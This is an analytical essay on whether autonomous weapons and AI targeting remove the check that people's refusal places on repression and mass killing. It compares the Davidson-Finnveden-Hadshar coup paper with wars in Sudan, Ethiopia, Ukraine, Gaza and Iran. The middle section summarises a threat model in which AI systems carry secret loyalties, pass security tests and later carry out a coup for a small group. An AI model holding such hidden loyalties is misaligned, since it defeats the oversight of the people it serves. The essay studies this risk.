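The argument predates AI weapons. In *Reflections on Violence*, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969) asked how revolutions ever succeed when governments are so much better armed than the rebels. She answered that a government's advantage lasts only as long as its soldiers and police obey. Once they stop obeying, the weapons are no use to the government, and in the Hungarian Revolution the weapons changed hands within hours. She distinguished violence, which depends on tools, from power, which depends on people acting together. In her view, no government had ever relied on violence alone, because even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers.

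She allowed one possible exception, robot soldiers, which could remove people from the process and let one man with a button destroy anyone he pleased. She repeated the passage in her 1970 book *On Violence*. At the time, some forecasters expected robots to make human soldiers obsolete within a very few years. More than half a century later, that has not happened, which is a reason for some caution about newer forecasts.

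Arendt was writing about how rulers stay in power, and her argument applies less directly to massacre. She thought violence could always destroy power, and that Gandhi's movement would have ended in massacre and submission if it had faced Stalin or Hitler. A ruler can kill many people without broad support if he has enough obedient men. Robot soldiers would help him most when he wants to attack his own people and his men might side with them.

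Russell (2016) makes a similar argument in *Robots in war*. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need the support of almost a whole nation-state. He argues that a million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to acquire and program them, with no pilots, support staff or medics. He therefore classes them as weapons of mass destruction. He also thinks they suit repression, because bribes and pleas for mercy would not work on them.

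Tom Malinowski, then Washington director of Human Rights Watch, argued in a 2012 article for the group that autonomous weapons could replace soldiers in repression. He listed leaders who failed to take or keep power because their troops would not fire on the public, including the Soviet coup plotters of 1991 and Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. If Syria's Bashar al-Assad had drones that fired automatically on any group of more than five people, he wrote, Assad would have "an army that will never refuse an order". When Assad's soldiers deserted in large numbers, he had to rely on militias, foreign allies and aircraft. With such drones, he might have kept more of the country and depended less on Iran.

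### Nine kinds of work

A killing campaign involves at least nine kinds of work, and pulling a trigger is only one of them.

| Role | What machines do now | What they might do | What stays human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Nothing | Draft options for leaders | The decision to kill civilians |
| Commanding | AI targeting systems do some staff officers' work | Software passes orders straight from a leader to autonomous weapons | Somebody who activates the weapons and sets their limits |
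| Finding victims | Targeting systems sift calls, images and records; drones scout | Surveillance data replaces many informers and search parties | Informing and searching where data is poor; compiling registers |
| Guarding | Remote drones watch open ground | Autonomous weapons hold part of a cordon | Holding, moving and feeding captives |
| Killing | Remote drones take the killer away from the scene | Autonomous weapons replace the pilot | Launching the weapon |
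| Supplying | Robots carry some loads near front lines | More transport and factory work | Making, importing and paying for weapons |
| Maintaining | Very little | Some fault-finding | Repair and preparation, which take more people than before |
| Disposing of evidence | Very little | Delete or fake records | Burying bodies and silencing witnesses |
| Keeping bystanders passive | Surveillance software does some censors' and police work | Fear of automated attack keeps people at home | Persuasion by officials, broadcasters and local leaders |

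The change in the row on finding victims is easy to underrate because AI targeting systems don't kill anyone by themselves. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that an American army corps using the Maven targeting software did in exercises with about 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than a war, and other technology had improved since 2003, but a saving a tenth as large would still be substantial.

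Much of the labour in the Rwandan genocide went into finding people. A regime with phone records, cameras and a register of ethnicity might need far fewer searchers and informers. It would probably save less labour in a place like rural Rwanda in 1994, where such data hardly existed and many victims hid in the bush.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) warns that targeting tools that rely on phone data are unreliable, partly because the data cannot establish who is holding the phone. Such mistakes are a serious problem for an army that wants to spare civilians, but they matter little to a perpetrator who wants to kill everyone in a district.

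Guarding captives is harder to automate. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said that drones and ground robots had taken a Russian position without infantry, and that the surviving soldiers had followed a drone to Ukrainian lines. Those soldiers preferred captivity to fighting on, but people who expect their captors to kill them will run or hide, and holding thousands of them takes guards, food and vehicles. An attacker can avoid this work by not holding anyone, but then many people escape, as they did from the Bosnian towns that small armed groups emptied in 1992.

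Machines have done even less of the work of hiding the dead. From 1942 the SS forced prisoners to dig up and burn bodies at many of its killing sites. A drone attack leaves the bodies where they fall, along with wreckage that investigators can often use to trace the weapon.

Keeping bystanders passive may take fewer people than it used to. Human Rights Watch quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who thinks tyrants could stay in power by threatening automated violence while rarely using it. Fear of the police already works this way, but protesters know they can sometimes win over policemen.

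### How many people stand behind a drone

Russell's argument depends on one person being able to launch many weapons. Most armed drones used in combat in 2025 did not work that way. When Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones that June, President Volodymyr Zelensky said each had its own pilot. The attack took more than 18 months to prepare.

Software has begun to reduce the number of people needed per drone. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 on a Ukrainian unit that used software from a company called Swarmer to coordinate several drones in one attack. A typical mission with three drones still took three people, one per drone, but would have taken nine without the software.

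In trials, one person has overseen far more drones. In a 2021 experiment by DARPA, the American military's research agency, one person directed 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that a single soldier had supervised more than 200. These figures are weak evidence of how the drones would perform against an army that jams their signals and shoots them down. Unarmed villagers would do neither, so the trials may be a better guide to an attack on them than to a battle.

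The pilot is also only one of the people needed to operate a drone. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that it took 168 people to keep one Predator, a large remotely piloted aircraft, in the air for 24 hours, while a mission by an F-16 fighter took fewer than 100. Small drones need far fewer people, but Ukrainian crews commonly include people who navigate, prepare the drones and bring up supplies.

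Suppose an attacker has *D* drones, one person can direct *r* of them, and each drone takes the work of *h* other people to store, prepare and replace. Then:

people needed = D × (1/r + h)

With 1,000 drones, one pilot for each, and *h* at an invented value of 0.2, the attacker needs 1,200 people, of whom 200 do work other than flying. If one person can direct 100 drones, the total drops to 210. If one person can direct all 1,000, it drops to 201, which removes only nine more people because few pilots were left to replace. Autonomy therefore greatly reduces the headcount, but not to the few people Russell describes. For that, *h* would also have to fall almost to zero, or the attacker would have to buy the labour from people who don't know what it is for.

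The second possibility is real. For example, a worker who assembles motors for hobby drones contributes to whatever a buyer later does with them, but has no opportunity to refuse.

### Counting only whoever pulls the trigger

Comparing an autonomous weapon only with the person who would otherwise have fired the gun, the usual error in this debate, can leave out most of the people who carry out a mass atrocity. If machines had done all the work of the roughly 450 SS men and auxiliaries at the three Reinhard camps, Bajohr's total of German and Austrian perpetrators would have fallen by about 0.2 percent. The police who cleared the ghettos, the officials who arranged the deportations and the railwaymen who ran the trains would still have had the same work to do.

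In Rwanda, a machine that could only kill would have been most useful against crowds in churches and stadiums, where guns already did much of the killing. It would have been less useful in the searches, because it could not find people. The headcount argument is strongest for a weapon that could do both, which would have replaced far more of the participants.

Counting everyone in the supply chain as a person who might refuse is equally misleading. Most participants in past killings were easy to replace, and the refusals that hindered organisers came from a few people in authority. So it helps to ask how many people could each stop or seriously delay a campaign by refusing.

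If 20 people hold such positions and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. With three people, it is 27 percent. A ruler who needs only three can also choose them more carefully. If careful selection lowers each one's chance of refusing to 2 percent, the chance that at least one refuses is about 6 percent.

Real refusals are not independent, since one can set off others. A single refusal may also fail, as Xu Qinxian's did. Still, by this reasoning, replacing 17 key officials could remove more of the check than replacing thousands of riflemen, and nobody could detect the change by counting soldiers.

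Machines may also make the remaining people less likely to refuse, since Milgram's volunteers were more willing to keep giving shocks when the victim was further away. But distance does not remove all distress. In a 2013 study of US Air Force pilots, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber found that drone pilots received mental-health diagnoses at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft. Drone pilots often watch the people they attack for hours beforehand and see the result on screen, while someone who activates an autonomous weapon might see neither the people nor the result.

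### Coups without supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest current case that replacing human cooperation removes a check on power. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, published it in April 2025. Like Arendt, the three start from the fact that even dictators rely on others. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, so anyone who wants to seize a state must win over many people. AI that could do all these jobs would end that dependence, and one person or a very small group could then take power even in an established democracy.

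They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state or military commander could replace personnel with AI systems loyal only to that person. The leaders of an AI company could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few officials could gain sole access to AI with superhuman ability in areas such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gather power until a coup is possible. They add that plotters need not replace a whole army, since in the past a few battalions have been enough when the other forces stayed out of it.

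Many coups kill few people, but those who can stop a coup can often stop an atrocity too. In Butare, the Rwandan government had to remove the prefect, Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, before large massacres could spread. If the prefecture's police and administration had run on software controlled from the capital, the government could have started the killing without dismissing anyone. On this argument, AI that does the work of officials may be more dangerous than AI that aims weapons, since officials' refusal delayed killing in Butare and prevented deportations in Bulgaria.

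The argument depends on AI that can do the work of officers, civil servants and engineers in general, and on governments letting it do that work. Today's AI weapons replace pilots and analysts, which is a much smaller change. Generals and ministers also have reason to avoid becoming replaceable, and they would still command people during the years of transition. But each step would have a good military reason, such as saving soldiers' lives or keeping up with an enemy, so I would not expect generals to be good at recognizing when to object.

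### New people who could refuse

Machines also need people, including engineers, manufacturers, cloud companies and AI developers. Critics of the headcount argument say that these people become essential and could refuse in the soldiers' place. Roger Berkowitz accepts in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) that somebody must build, program and maintain drones. But he doubts that they would refuse, because programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than soldiers and secret agents can.

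They also do most of their work before the killing. An engineer who resigns after a massacre cannot take back drones that the army already has. A supplier has more influence when the customer depends on a continuing service, such as cloud storage, a satellite link or access to an AI model. In 2025 and 2026, three companies restricted such services.

In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. By then, according to *The Guardian*, the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre and was planning to transfer them to Amazon. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military.

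The second dispute was between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic, whose contract terms barred the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, and the company refused. Its chief executive gave a practical reason in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, writing that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons may one day prove critical for national defence.

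President Donald Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Other companies were available. Common Dreams reported during the dispute that Elon Musk's xAI had signed an agreement with the Pentagon and that Google was close to one.

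The courts have disagreed about the punishment. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down a set of measures against Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found "unlawful retaliation". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October.

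Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that the Pentagon did not wait for the outcome and had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September. The company's refusal inconvenienced the Pentagon for perhaps seven months. Anthropic was much like a policeman who opted out of the shooting at Józefów, because others were ready to take its place, though it suffered more for refusing than he did.

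The dispute also showed that a company can build its refusal into a product. Stanciuc reports that the appeals court found restrictions inside Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. A presidential memo in June 2026 partly prevented this kind of refusal. According to Constantin, it bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves first.

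The third company, SpaceX, had a much larger effect. Russian forces in Ukraine had been using its Starlink satellite terminals without authorisation, including on drones. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government restricted service in Ukraine to registered terminals. Ukrainian officials said Russian units lost communications along much of the front, and Ukrainian troops retook some ground. The cut-off took effect almost at once, and the Russians had no equivalent ready. But SpaceX was siding with one army against another, which is easier for a company than defying its own government.

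None of these customers had announced a plan to kill large numbers of civilians. A government with such a plan could choose suppliers it controls, or use AI models that anyone can download and that their developers cannot switch off. Suppliers can probably do more to restrain a government that uses foreign technology and commits atrocities without planning them in advance than one that prepares for years.

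### Rage, compassion and systems

If machines replaced soldiers, soldiers' emotions would also no longer affect the killing. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks this could be an improvement. *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?* (Dawes, 2022), a paper for the campaign group Article 36, uses Paul Scharre's summary of Arkin's view. In this view, soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, none of which a machine feels. Programmers could make a machine incapable of breaking the laws of war, and it could stop killing the instant the killing became unlawful.

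Human Rights Watch grants that machines would not act out of fear or anger, but says they would also lack people's natural reluctance to kill. It argues that compassion and judgment help police and soldiers hold back, and that a machine could not read a frightened person's intentions or calm that person down.

Dawes, who has interviewed war criminals, blames atrocities on the systems around soldiers, such as training that presents an enemy population as inferior, more than on soldiers' own cruelty, panic or rage. Decades of research have found no personality that sets perpetrators apart from millions of other people. A machine is a product of the same systems and may absorb the same prejudices through its data. Dawes does think that people hesitate to harm somebody in front of them, and that autonomous weapons weaken this inhibition by putting victims at a distance and making users feel less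 responsible.

*Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) makes a related argument from history, using three ideas from the psychologist Herbert Kelman. Authorisation lets people treat killing as somebody else's decision, routine keeps them busy with details, and dehumanisation removes the victims from moral consideration. In Vietnam the American command measured progress by counting enemy dead, which gave units a reason to count civilians as enemies. The later American drone programme began with confirmed, senior terrorists and moved on to much less certain targets. Barack Obama said that its machinery had started becoming too easy and that he had to impose reforms. Renic and Schwarz do not equate such killing with the Nazi genocide, but think the same processes were at work in a milder form.

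The view about systems fits the largest killings best. Trapp's policemen were not in a rage at Józefów, and Trapp was in tears. Organisers in Rwanda used radio, orders, loot and armed visitors to get people to take part. Replacing the killers with machines that feel no anger would have removed little of what drove either campaign. Russell adds that Arkin's defenders cannot expect dictators and terrorists to set their machines to obey the laws of war, since those defenders say even well-trained soldiers break them.

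Arkin's argument is stronger for massacres by soldiers in the field. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers whose company had lost men to mines and booby traps killed at least 347 Vietnamese villagers. A machine that obeyed the laws of war would not have killed them. But the soldiers' officers had also told them to expect only enemies in the village, and a machine with those instructions might have killed everyone. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who was very angry that day, landed between the soldiers and some of the villagers, told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked, and got about a dozen people out.

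Article 36's argument about systems is a problem for Human Rights Watch, its ally in the campaign against these weapons. If a system can turn almost anyone into a killer, soldiers were never much of a safeguard, and replacing them would remove little protection. But the German evidence suggests that compassion made killing harder to organise, even though it rarely prevented it. To overcome its men's revulsion, the SS had to use alcohol, bonus pay, lighter duties for the unwilling, and a change in the method of killing. Machines would remove that difficulty, which was greater in repression, where soldiers might side with the crowd.

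A machine would refuse an order only if somebody had given it rules for refusing, and Arkin is right that this is possible. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want AI systems to follow rules that block their use in a coup. Malinowski objected in 2012 that an unscrupulous government could turn off a weapon's ethical rules. For most weapons that a state builds for itself, nobody outside the state would know whether those rules were on.

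## Checking the answer against Gaza, Sudan, Ukraine and Ethiopia

Armed drones and AI targeting systems have played a part in several recent wars that killed many civilians. If these weapons matter because they are cheap, at least one attacker should have begun killing on a much larger scale after getting them. If they matter because they require fewer people to take part in the killing, deaths should have grown faster than the number of participants, or the killing should have continued after people refused to take part. If they matter little, most civilians in these wars should have died by older methods. Sudan comes first because gunmen did most of the killing there in one period and drones in the next.

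### El Fasher

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have fought Sudan's army since April 2023. On 26 October 2025 they captured El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in the western region of Darfur, after a siege of about 18 months. The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026), which reports to the UN Human Rights Council, interviewed 320 witnesses and victims from the area.

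The siege killed people long before the RSF took the city. RSF fighters turned back or attacked food trucks and shelled markets and communal kitchens. Residents ate livestock feed, and when that ran out they soaked animal hides and ate those. The RSF also dug trenches and raised earth walls around the city to keep people in. By late August 2025, Yale University researchers had found more than 31 kilometres of walls in satellite images. At checkpoints, fighters robbed, detained or shot people who tried to leave, especially men.

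Nobody counted the people who starved in El Fasher, Sudan. IPC's *Sudan* (2025), an analysis by the international body that classifies hunger crises, reports famine in the city as of September. The IPC's threshold for famine includes two deaths from hunger or disease per 10,000 people per day, which would mean 52 deaths a day, or roughly 1,500 a month, in a city of about 260,000. The true rate may have been quite different, because the IPC can classify a famine without a measured death rate.

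Drones and artillery could hit people inside the army's lines, where RSF fighters could not yet go. On 19 September, an RSF drone struck a mosque during dawn prayers and killed around 70 people. Three weeks later, drones and artillery hit a centre housing displaced families, and survivors saw 30 to 50 bodies. The Associated Press's *At least 6,000 killed over 3 days during RSF attack* (2026) reports about 300 more deaths from shelling and drone attacks on Abu Shouk, a camp for displaced people, on 23 and 24 October. Even if drones had caused every death in these three attacks, they would have killed about 420 people.

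Far more people died once the RSF entered the city. The army received orders to withdraw on 24 October, and RSF jamming cut communication among the remaining defenders. The UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR) documented more than 6,000 killings between 25 and 27 October, about 4,400 in the city and 1,600 among people trying to flee. RSF fighters fired heavy weapons into a crowd of 1,000 at a university dormitory and killed around 500. They executed about 600 others in university buildings. On 28 October, just after the period OHCHR counted, they killed at least 460 people at a maternity hospital.

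The killers found their victims without software. The RSF posted men at the three main exits from the city and along the walls. They separated men from women and children, and often tied the men's hands and shot them in groups of ten to twenty. They asked people their tribe. One woman from the Zaghawa, a non-Arab people, escaped rape by pretending to be Arab and speaking the dialect. Other fighters chased people across open country in vehicles. Of 63 civilians who fled together one night, seven reached the town of Tawilah.

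Before October 2025 the RSF already had men and guns, but it gained access to the city only when the army left. Drones and jamming helped to wear the defenders down, as did artillery and hunger. Firearms had a similar role at Tambata in Rwanda. The UN mission also reports signs of outside logistical support in breach of an arms embargo, and foreign mercenaries with advanced weapons and communications. If the RSF hired foreigners for technical work, it may well have been short of technicians, but there is little sign that it was short of men willing to kill. Fighters filmed themselves executing people, and commanders gave orders to kill. Other RSF members eventually stopped one commander who was shooting people at the university, but by then hundreds were dead.

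The mission does not estimate how many fighters took part, and applying Rwanda's ratio of killers to victims would give only a guess.

The death toll in El Fasher is uncertain by a factor of about ten. UN News (2026) quotes OHCHR's warning that the true figure is "undoubtedly significantly higher" than 6,000. allAfrica's *Soudan* (2026), a Radio France Internationale article from a year after the city fell, reports that there was still no reliable count and that Yale researchers thought several tens of thousands had died. But the Yale team says its images cannot show how many people died. JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher* (2025) reports that the team found at least 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains in the images. The Irish Times' *At least 60,000 murdered in Sudanese city, which resembles ‘a slaughterhouse’* (2025) takes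 its figure from a British MP, who was repeating what an unnamed academic told a private briefing. El Fasher alone would pass Valentino's threshold for mass killing if 60,000 people died there, but only the lower thresholds that some other scholars use if 6,000 did.

The UN mission concluded that the only reasonable inference from the RSF's conduct was that it intended to destroy the Zaghawa and the Fur, another non-Arab people, in whole or in part. The RSF's leader, General Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, has acknowledged abuses by his fighters but disputes their scale.

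### Sudan's drone attacks in 2026

Volker Türk, who heads OHCHR, says in *Remarks to the Interactive Dialogue on the human rights situation* (2026) that the killings of civilians his office documented in Sudan rose more than two and a half times in 2025. In 2026 drones became the main cause of the civilian deaths his office could confirm. The figures below come from a UN press release in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), with the drone deaths for January to June calculated by subtraction.

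| Period in 2026 | Confirmed civilian deaths | Killed by drones | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 1,390 | about 1,110 | 80% |
| July–October | 840 | about 520 | 62% |
| Total | 2,230 | about 1,630 | 73% |

Both sides carried out these attacks. In the first half of the year, OHCHR documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets, 20 on civilian vehicles and 16 on health facilities. More than two-thirds of the casualties were in the Kordofan region, where much of the fighting had moved.

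The share is high partly because other killing had fallen since El Fasher. By the confirmed count, drones killed an average of five or six civilians a day. In El Fasher the RSF killed about 2,000 people a day for three days, so it killed more people there in an average day than drones killed across the whole country in ten months.

OHCHR (2026) called drones "high-tech and relatively cheap weapons" in March, and their price helps to explain who uses them. Sudan's army had combat aircraft when the war began and the RSF did not, but drones let the RSF attack towns far behind the front. According to OHCHR, the RSF hit power and fuel stations in 11 states with 29 drone strikes between 20 October and 4 November 2026, and the blackouts interrupted dialysis, surgery and water supplies. The count of drone deaths would probably leave out a patient who died because the power failed.

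In May, OHCHR warned in *Türk issues high alert on widening Sudan conflict amid increased use of drones* that drones would let the fighting continue through the rainy season, which used to slow ground operations. Drones can fly over mud, so they could remove the kind of obstacle that kept militiamen out of some Rwandan villages.

The later figures support the warning only in part. Drones killed at least 880 civilians from January to April, or about 220 a month. They killed about 520 from July to October, but allAfrica reported at least 306 deaths in the first three weeks of October. If those were all civilians, drones killed about 70 civilians a month from July to September. So drone attacks continued through the rains but killed roughly a third as many civilians a month as early in the year. Shifting front lines may explain some of the difference.

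### Tigray

In Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, hunger and untreated illness killed far more people than drones did. From November 2020 to November 2022, the federal government, forces from the neighbouring Amhara region and Eritrea's army fought forces loyal to Tigray's ruling party. Researchers at Ghent University estimated in 2022 that 300,000 to 500,000 civilians had died. They attributed 50,000 to 100,000 of these deaths to direct killing, 150,000 to 200,000 to hunger, and more than 100,000 to a lack of medical care. Members of the group later lowered the total to between 162,000 and 378,000.

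OHCHR recorded 304 civilian deaths from air strikes between late November 2021 and the end of February 2022. In one of these attacks, a drone killed more than 50 people at a camp for displaced families in Dedebit. Even if air strikes killed ten times that many people over the whole war, they would account for less than 2 percent of the lowest Ghent total. Soldiers carried out the larger massacres with ordinary guns. Amnesty International reported that Eritrean troops killed hundreds of civilians in the town of Axum in November 2020.

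The blockade of Tigray needed no new technology. After federal troops left the region's capital in June 2021, the authorities cut off banking, electricity and telephones and let in only a small part of the food, fuel and medicine that people needed. Soldiers had to hold the roads and officials had to withhold permits, but few of them would have seen anyone die. In September 2022, a UN commission of experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the government had used starvation as a method of warfare. The government denied blocking aid.

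In Ethiopia, drones probably affected civilians more by changing the course of the war than through direct strikes. Late in 2021, Tigrayan forces were advancing towards Addis Ababa, and the government's new drones helped turn them back. The blockade of Tigray then lasted, with some easing, until the peace agreement a year later. If the government had lost the war that winter, the blockade would have ended sooner, though nobody can know how many people would have died afterwards.

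The Ethiopian government already had combat jets, so it could attack places its soldiers could not enter before it had drones. Drones made such attacks easier to repeat. When a rebellion spread in Amhara in 2023, OHCHR counted 248 civilians killed in 18 drone strikes between August and December.

The death estimates for Tigray are the least reliable for any of these wars. The government cut communications and kept most journalists out, and the Ghent team estimated hunger deaths largely from reports of how little food people had. The gap between the low and high estimates of hunger deaths is larger than the entire confirmed civilian toll in Ukraine.

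### Kherson

UN monitors in Ukraine verify civilian deaths one at a time and treat their totals as minimums. They confirmed about 15,000 between Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and the end of 2025. Short-range drones, which a pilot steers by live video, killed 226 civilians in 2024 and 577 in 2025, or 23 percent of the 2,514 civilian deaths confirmed that year. Missiles, long-range drones, bombs and artillery caused most of the others.

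The best evidence that some of these attacks were deliberate comes from around Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine. Russian troops retreated from the city across the Dnipro river in November 2022. From July 2024 their drone crews attacked people on the Ukrainian bank, including pedestrians, cyclists, drivers and ambulance crews. A separate UN commission of inquiry reasoned that the pilots could see on their screens whom they were attacking. It concluded in May 2025 that the attacks amounted to murder as a crime against humanity.

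By October 2025 the commission had documented the same pattern along more than 300 kilometres of the river. It counted more than 200 dead and 2,000 injured since July 2024. It also found that the attacks amounted to forcible transfer, because they had driven thousands of people from their homes. Russia denies targeting civilians and says Ukrainian drones kill civilians in the territory it occupies. The commission could not check that claim because Russia does not cooperate with it.

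Russian artillery could already reach Kherson, so drones gave Russia less new reach there than they gave the RSF. Drones did make it affordable to attack one person at a time. An army would rarely use a guided missile on a cyclist, but it can use a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. The low price helps explain how Russian crews could attack individuals day after day, but it doesn't explain their motive.

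The attacks saved little labour, since each drone still had its own pilot, who watched the victim until the drone hit. Some crews posted their recordings online. Russian commanders seem to have had no difficulty finding people for this work, though distance may have made the work easier.

Short-range drones also wound many more people than they kill. In 2025 they injured 3,288 civilians in Ukraine, nearly six for every death. Men with rifles can kill the wounded, as RSF fighters did at the walls of El Fasher. According to OHCHR, Russian soldiers on the ground killed at least 441 civilians in parts of the Kyiv, Chernihiv and Sumy regions early in the war, mostly in about five weeks. The drone attacks along the Dnipro killed half as many in about fifteen months.

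### Lavender and Gospel

Israel began its campaign in Gaza after Hamas and allied groups killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. By the end of 2025, Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 70,000 Palestinian deaths, without separating fighters from civilians. A household survey led by the economist Michael Spagat estimated about 75,000 violent deaths by early January 2025, when the ministry had counted about 46,000, so the ministry had probably missed many deaths.

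Bombs and shells killed most of these people, and AI helped choose the targets. A system called Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and another called Lavender identifies people to target. Most of what the public knows about them comes from investigations by Yuval Abraham for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. For his April 2024 report on Lavender, he spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

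According to these officers, Lavender used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The army checked several hundred names by hand, found about 90 percent correct, and then let officers largely rely on the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure the target was male. Another program alerted officers when a man on the list came home, and the air force often bombed him there with his family. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.

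The army denied much of this. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to verify every target themselves. It also said officers weighed the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the day of the Hamas attack let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians per strike. In earlier conflicts the limit had rarely reached ten. The army told the newspaper that its rules had changed but remained lawful.

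Before the war, Israeli officers described a shortage of people that seems to have limited how many targets the army could attack. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, called people the bottleneck in both finding and approving targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza, while a machine had produced 100 in one day. This is the best evidence from any of the four wars that AI can replace people whose scarcity had limited attacks. However, those people were analysts, and pilots still flew the missions.

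Some of the time saved came from not checking the names carefully. At 20 seconds each, one officer could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour each, the list would take 18,500 hours, or a little over nine weeks for 50 analysts. Israel's army was large enough to find 50 analysts, but it attacked much sooner because commanders did not require that much review.

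Comparing the start of the 2023 war in Gaza with the 2014 war there gives a rough idea of how much software could have added. The target counts come from the Israeli army, and the death counts come from the UN for 2014 and Gaza's health ministry for 2023.

| | 2014 war, 51 days | 2023 war, first 35 days |
|---|---|---|
| Targets attacked | 5,266–6,231 | about 15,000 |
| Targets per day | 103–122 | 429 |
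| Palestinian deaths | 2,251 | 11,078 |
| Deaths per day | 44 | 317 |
| Deaths per target | 0.36–0.43 | 0.74 |

Deaths per day rose about sevenfold. The army attacked roughly four times as many targets per day, and about twice as many people died per target. Software that finds targets could have caused, at most, the increase in targets. The increase in deaths per target is what one would expect when commanders accept more civilian deaths and bomb people at home. The increase in targets was also partly a decision, because after 7 October the government wanted a much larger campaign than in 2014. One officer Abraham interviewed said the number of names on Lavender's list depended on where the army set the threshold. The comparison is crude, because the deaths include those from ground fighting and a target can be anything from a field to a block of flats.

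Weapon costs also affected the method of killing in Gaza. Officers told Abraham that the army used unguided bombs against junior militants because it did not want to waste expensive guided ones, which were in short supply. The unguided bombs could bring down a whole house on everyone inside. In this case a cheaper precise weapon might have killed fewer bystanders.

Closing a border crossing requires no targeting software. In August 2025 the IPC confirmed famine in the area around Gaza City, after Israel had blocked or restricted supplies for months. Israel rejected the finding.

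A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Amnesty International, the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem and the International Association of Genocide Scholars had already reached that conclusion. Israel rejects the finding and says it is fighting Hamas, not the Palestinian people. The United States government and some Holocaust historians, including Norman Goda, also reject it. The British government said in September 2025 that it had not concluded that Israel was acting with genocidal intent. South Africa has brought a genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, which has yet to rule on it.

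The dispute over genocide depends little on Lavender or Gospel. The UN commission based its finding of genocide on the killing as a whole, the denial of food and medical care, the destruction of hospitals and statements by Israeli leaders. If the commission is right, the software sped up one part of a genocide, whereas if Israel is right, it was used in a war against Hamas. In the second case, the dispute is about how many civilian deaths the army was willing to cause.

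### Minab

AI targeting can also contribute to many unintended civilian deaths. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the American Maven system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. In November 2026, *Newsweek* reported that US officials quoted in the press had blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by then. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

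If those officials are right, Minab was a mistake. That doesn't make it lawful, but without intent it was not a mass atrocity. Better information would have prevented a mistake like this one, but it would have helped the RSF find more Zaghawa. Speed makes mistakes more dangerous, because an army that strikes 1,000 targets a day with a 1% error rate hits ten wrong places a day.

### The four wars compared

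| Case | What killed most civilians | How attackers found them | Toll | Evidence on cost or headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Fasher, October 2025 | Guns, often at close range; hunger deaths unknown | Walls, checkpoints, questions about tribe | Over 6,000 in three days, perhaps tens of thousands | Neither: the RSF lacked access |
| Sudan, January–October 2026 | Drones, among confirmed deaths | Strikes on markets, vehicles and other busy places | About 1,630 of 2,230 | Cost: the RSF gained reach without an air force |
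| Tigray, 2020–2022 | Hunger and lack of medical care | Blockade of a whole region | 162,000–500,000, by estimates | Neither: drones mainly helped the government's war effort |
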